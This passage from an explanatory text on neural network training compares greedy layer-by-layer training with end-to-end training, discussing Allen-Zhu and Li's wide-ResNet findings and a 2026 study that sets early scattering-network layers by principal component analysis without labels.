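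Those axes may still depend on the random start, even though the trained weights had little correlation with their starting values (about 0.13 for the first layer and less when deeper layers were included). If training kept only ten of a neuron's 1,000 input directions and left the proportions among those ten unchanged, the correlation would typically be only about 0.1, but the start would still have determined exactly where the neuron points within those ten. Guth and colleagues found this kind of amplification in scattering networks. Nobody has shown that it also explains the wide ResNet.

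Training the layers in order does not explain why the greedy method fails. When Allen-Zhu and Li added layers one at a time but kept training the lower ones, accuracy was almost the same as when all the layers were trained from the beginning. They argue that in ordinary training, too, higher layers don't learn complex parts of the task until the lower layers have trained enough, but that the lower layers still need to adjust in response to the higher ones.

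Some greedy methods give each layer a temporary substitute for the layers above, called an auxiliary network. Allen-Zhu and Li don't count these methods as evidence against their theory, because a deep auxiliary network can correct the layer below it. They note that in one such study, accuracy rose when the training signal could travel back through more layers. The success of such a method can therefore show that a layer can learn without the final network above it, but not that it can learn without any signal from above.

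### Early layers trained without labels

An early layer can also learn from the images alone. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, used an 11-layer scattering network with nine fixed wavelets in each layer. They set the pointwise weights, which mix the channels, by principal component analysis, starting with the first layer:

1. Pass images through the layers already set and through the next layer's wavelets.
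2. Find the directions in which the resulting activity varies most.
3. Use those directions as the pointwise weights, then move up to the next layer.

This process uses no labels and no error signal from later layers. Passi and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet pictures for this stage, then froze up to five layers and trained the rest with labels on miniImageNet, a smaller image classification dataset. Accuracy fell only a little even with five layers frozen, but it fell much more when the five frozen layers were random. The paper reports these results as curves, without the individual accuracies.

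The first layer is again a special case, because its pointwise weights only rotate their input. Three colour channels and nine wavelets give 27 numbers at each position, and the layer keeps all 27 principal components. Later layers receive more numbers than they keep, so they can select directions, and most of the advantage over random layers probably comes from these later layers.

Two controls suggest that the particular directions matter. When Passi and colleagues shuffled the pointwise weights after setting them, later training with labels went much as it does from a random start. Shuffling kept the individual values, but the weights no longer matched the directions in which the images varied. In the other control, they applied principal component analysis only to the last layer and left every layer below it random.

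In the test of this second control, people saw a group of pictures that strongly activated (or suppressed) one channel of the last layer, then had to pick out the other group that affected the channel in the same way. They were right 87 per cent of the time for the network set layer by layer, 60 per cent when the lower layers were random, and 68 per cent for a fully untrained network. So a later layer didn't form recognisable features just by picking out the main directions in the output of random layers. This doesn't contradict the random-feature experiments, because training with labels can find useful combinations that have low variance.

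Passi and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that freezing even three greedily trained layers hurt performance. The training signal might explain the difference. Training a layer alone on labels pushes it to solve the whole task, which can distort its features to fit what higher layers should learn. Principal component analysis doesn't use labels, so it can't distort features in this way. It may also keep more information for later layers, because it keeps whatever varies most in the images.

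The networks differ in other ways, however. Passi and colleagues' wavelets supply the spatial filters that an ordinary network has to learn, and their method's advantage over conventional training was largest when labelled images were scarce. They also conclude that strong classification still requires labels. Their result shows that, if the spatial filters are good, the channel mixing in several early layers doesn't need a signal from later layers, with only a small loss of accuracy. One could test the explanation by setting the first three layers of Allen-Zhu and Li's wide ResNet without labels, freezing them, and training the rest. If accuracy came close to 79 per cent, the problem would be greedy training on labels, and the early layers would not need correction from later ones.
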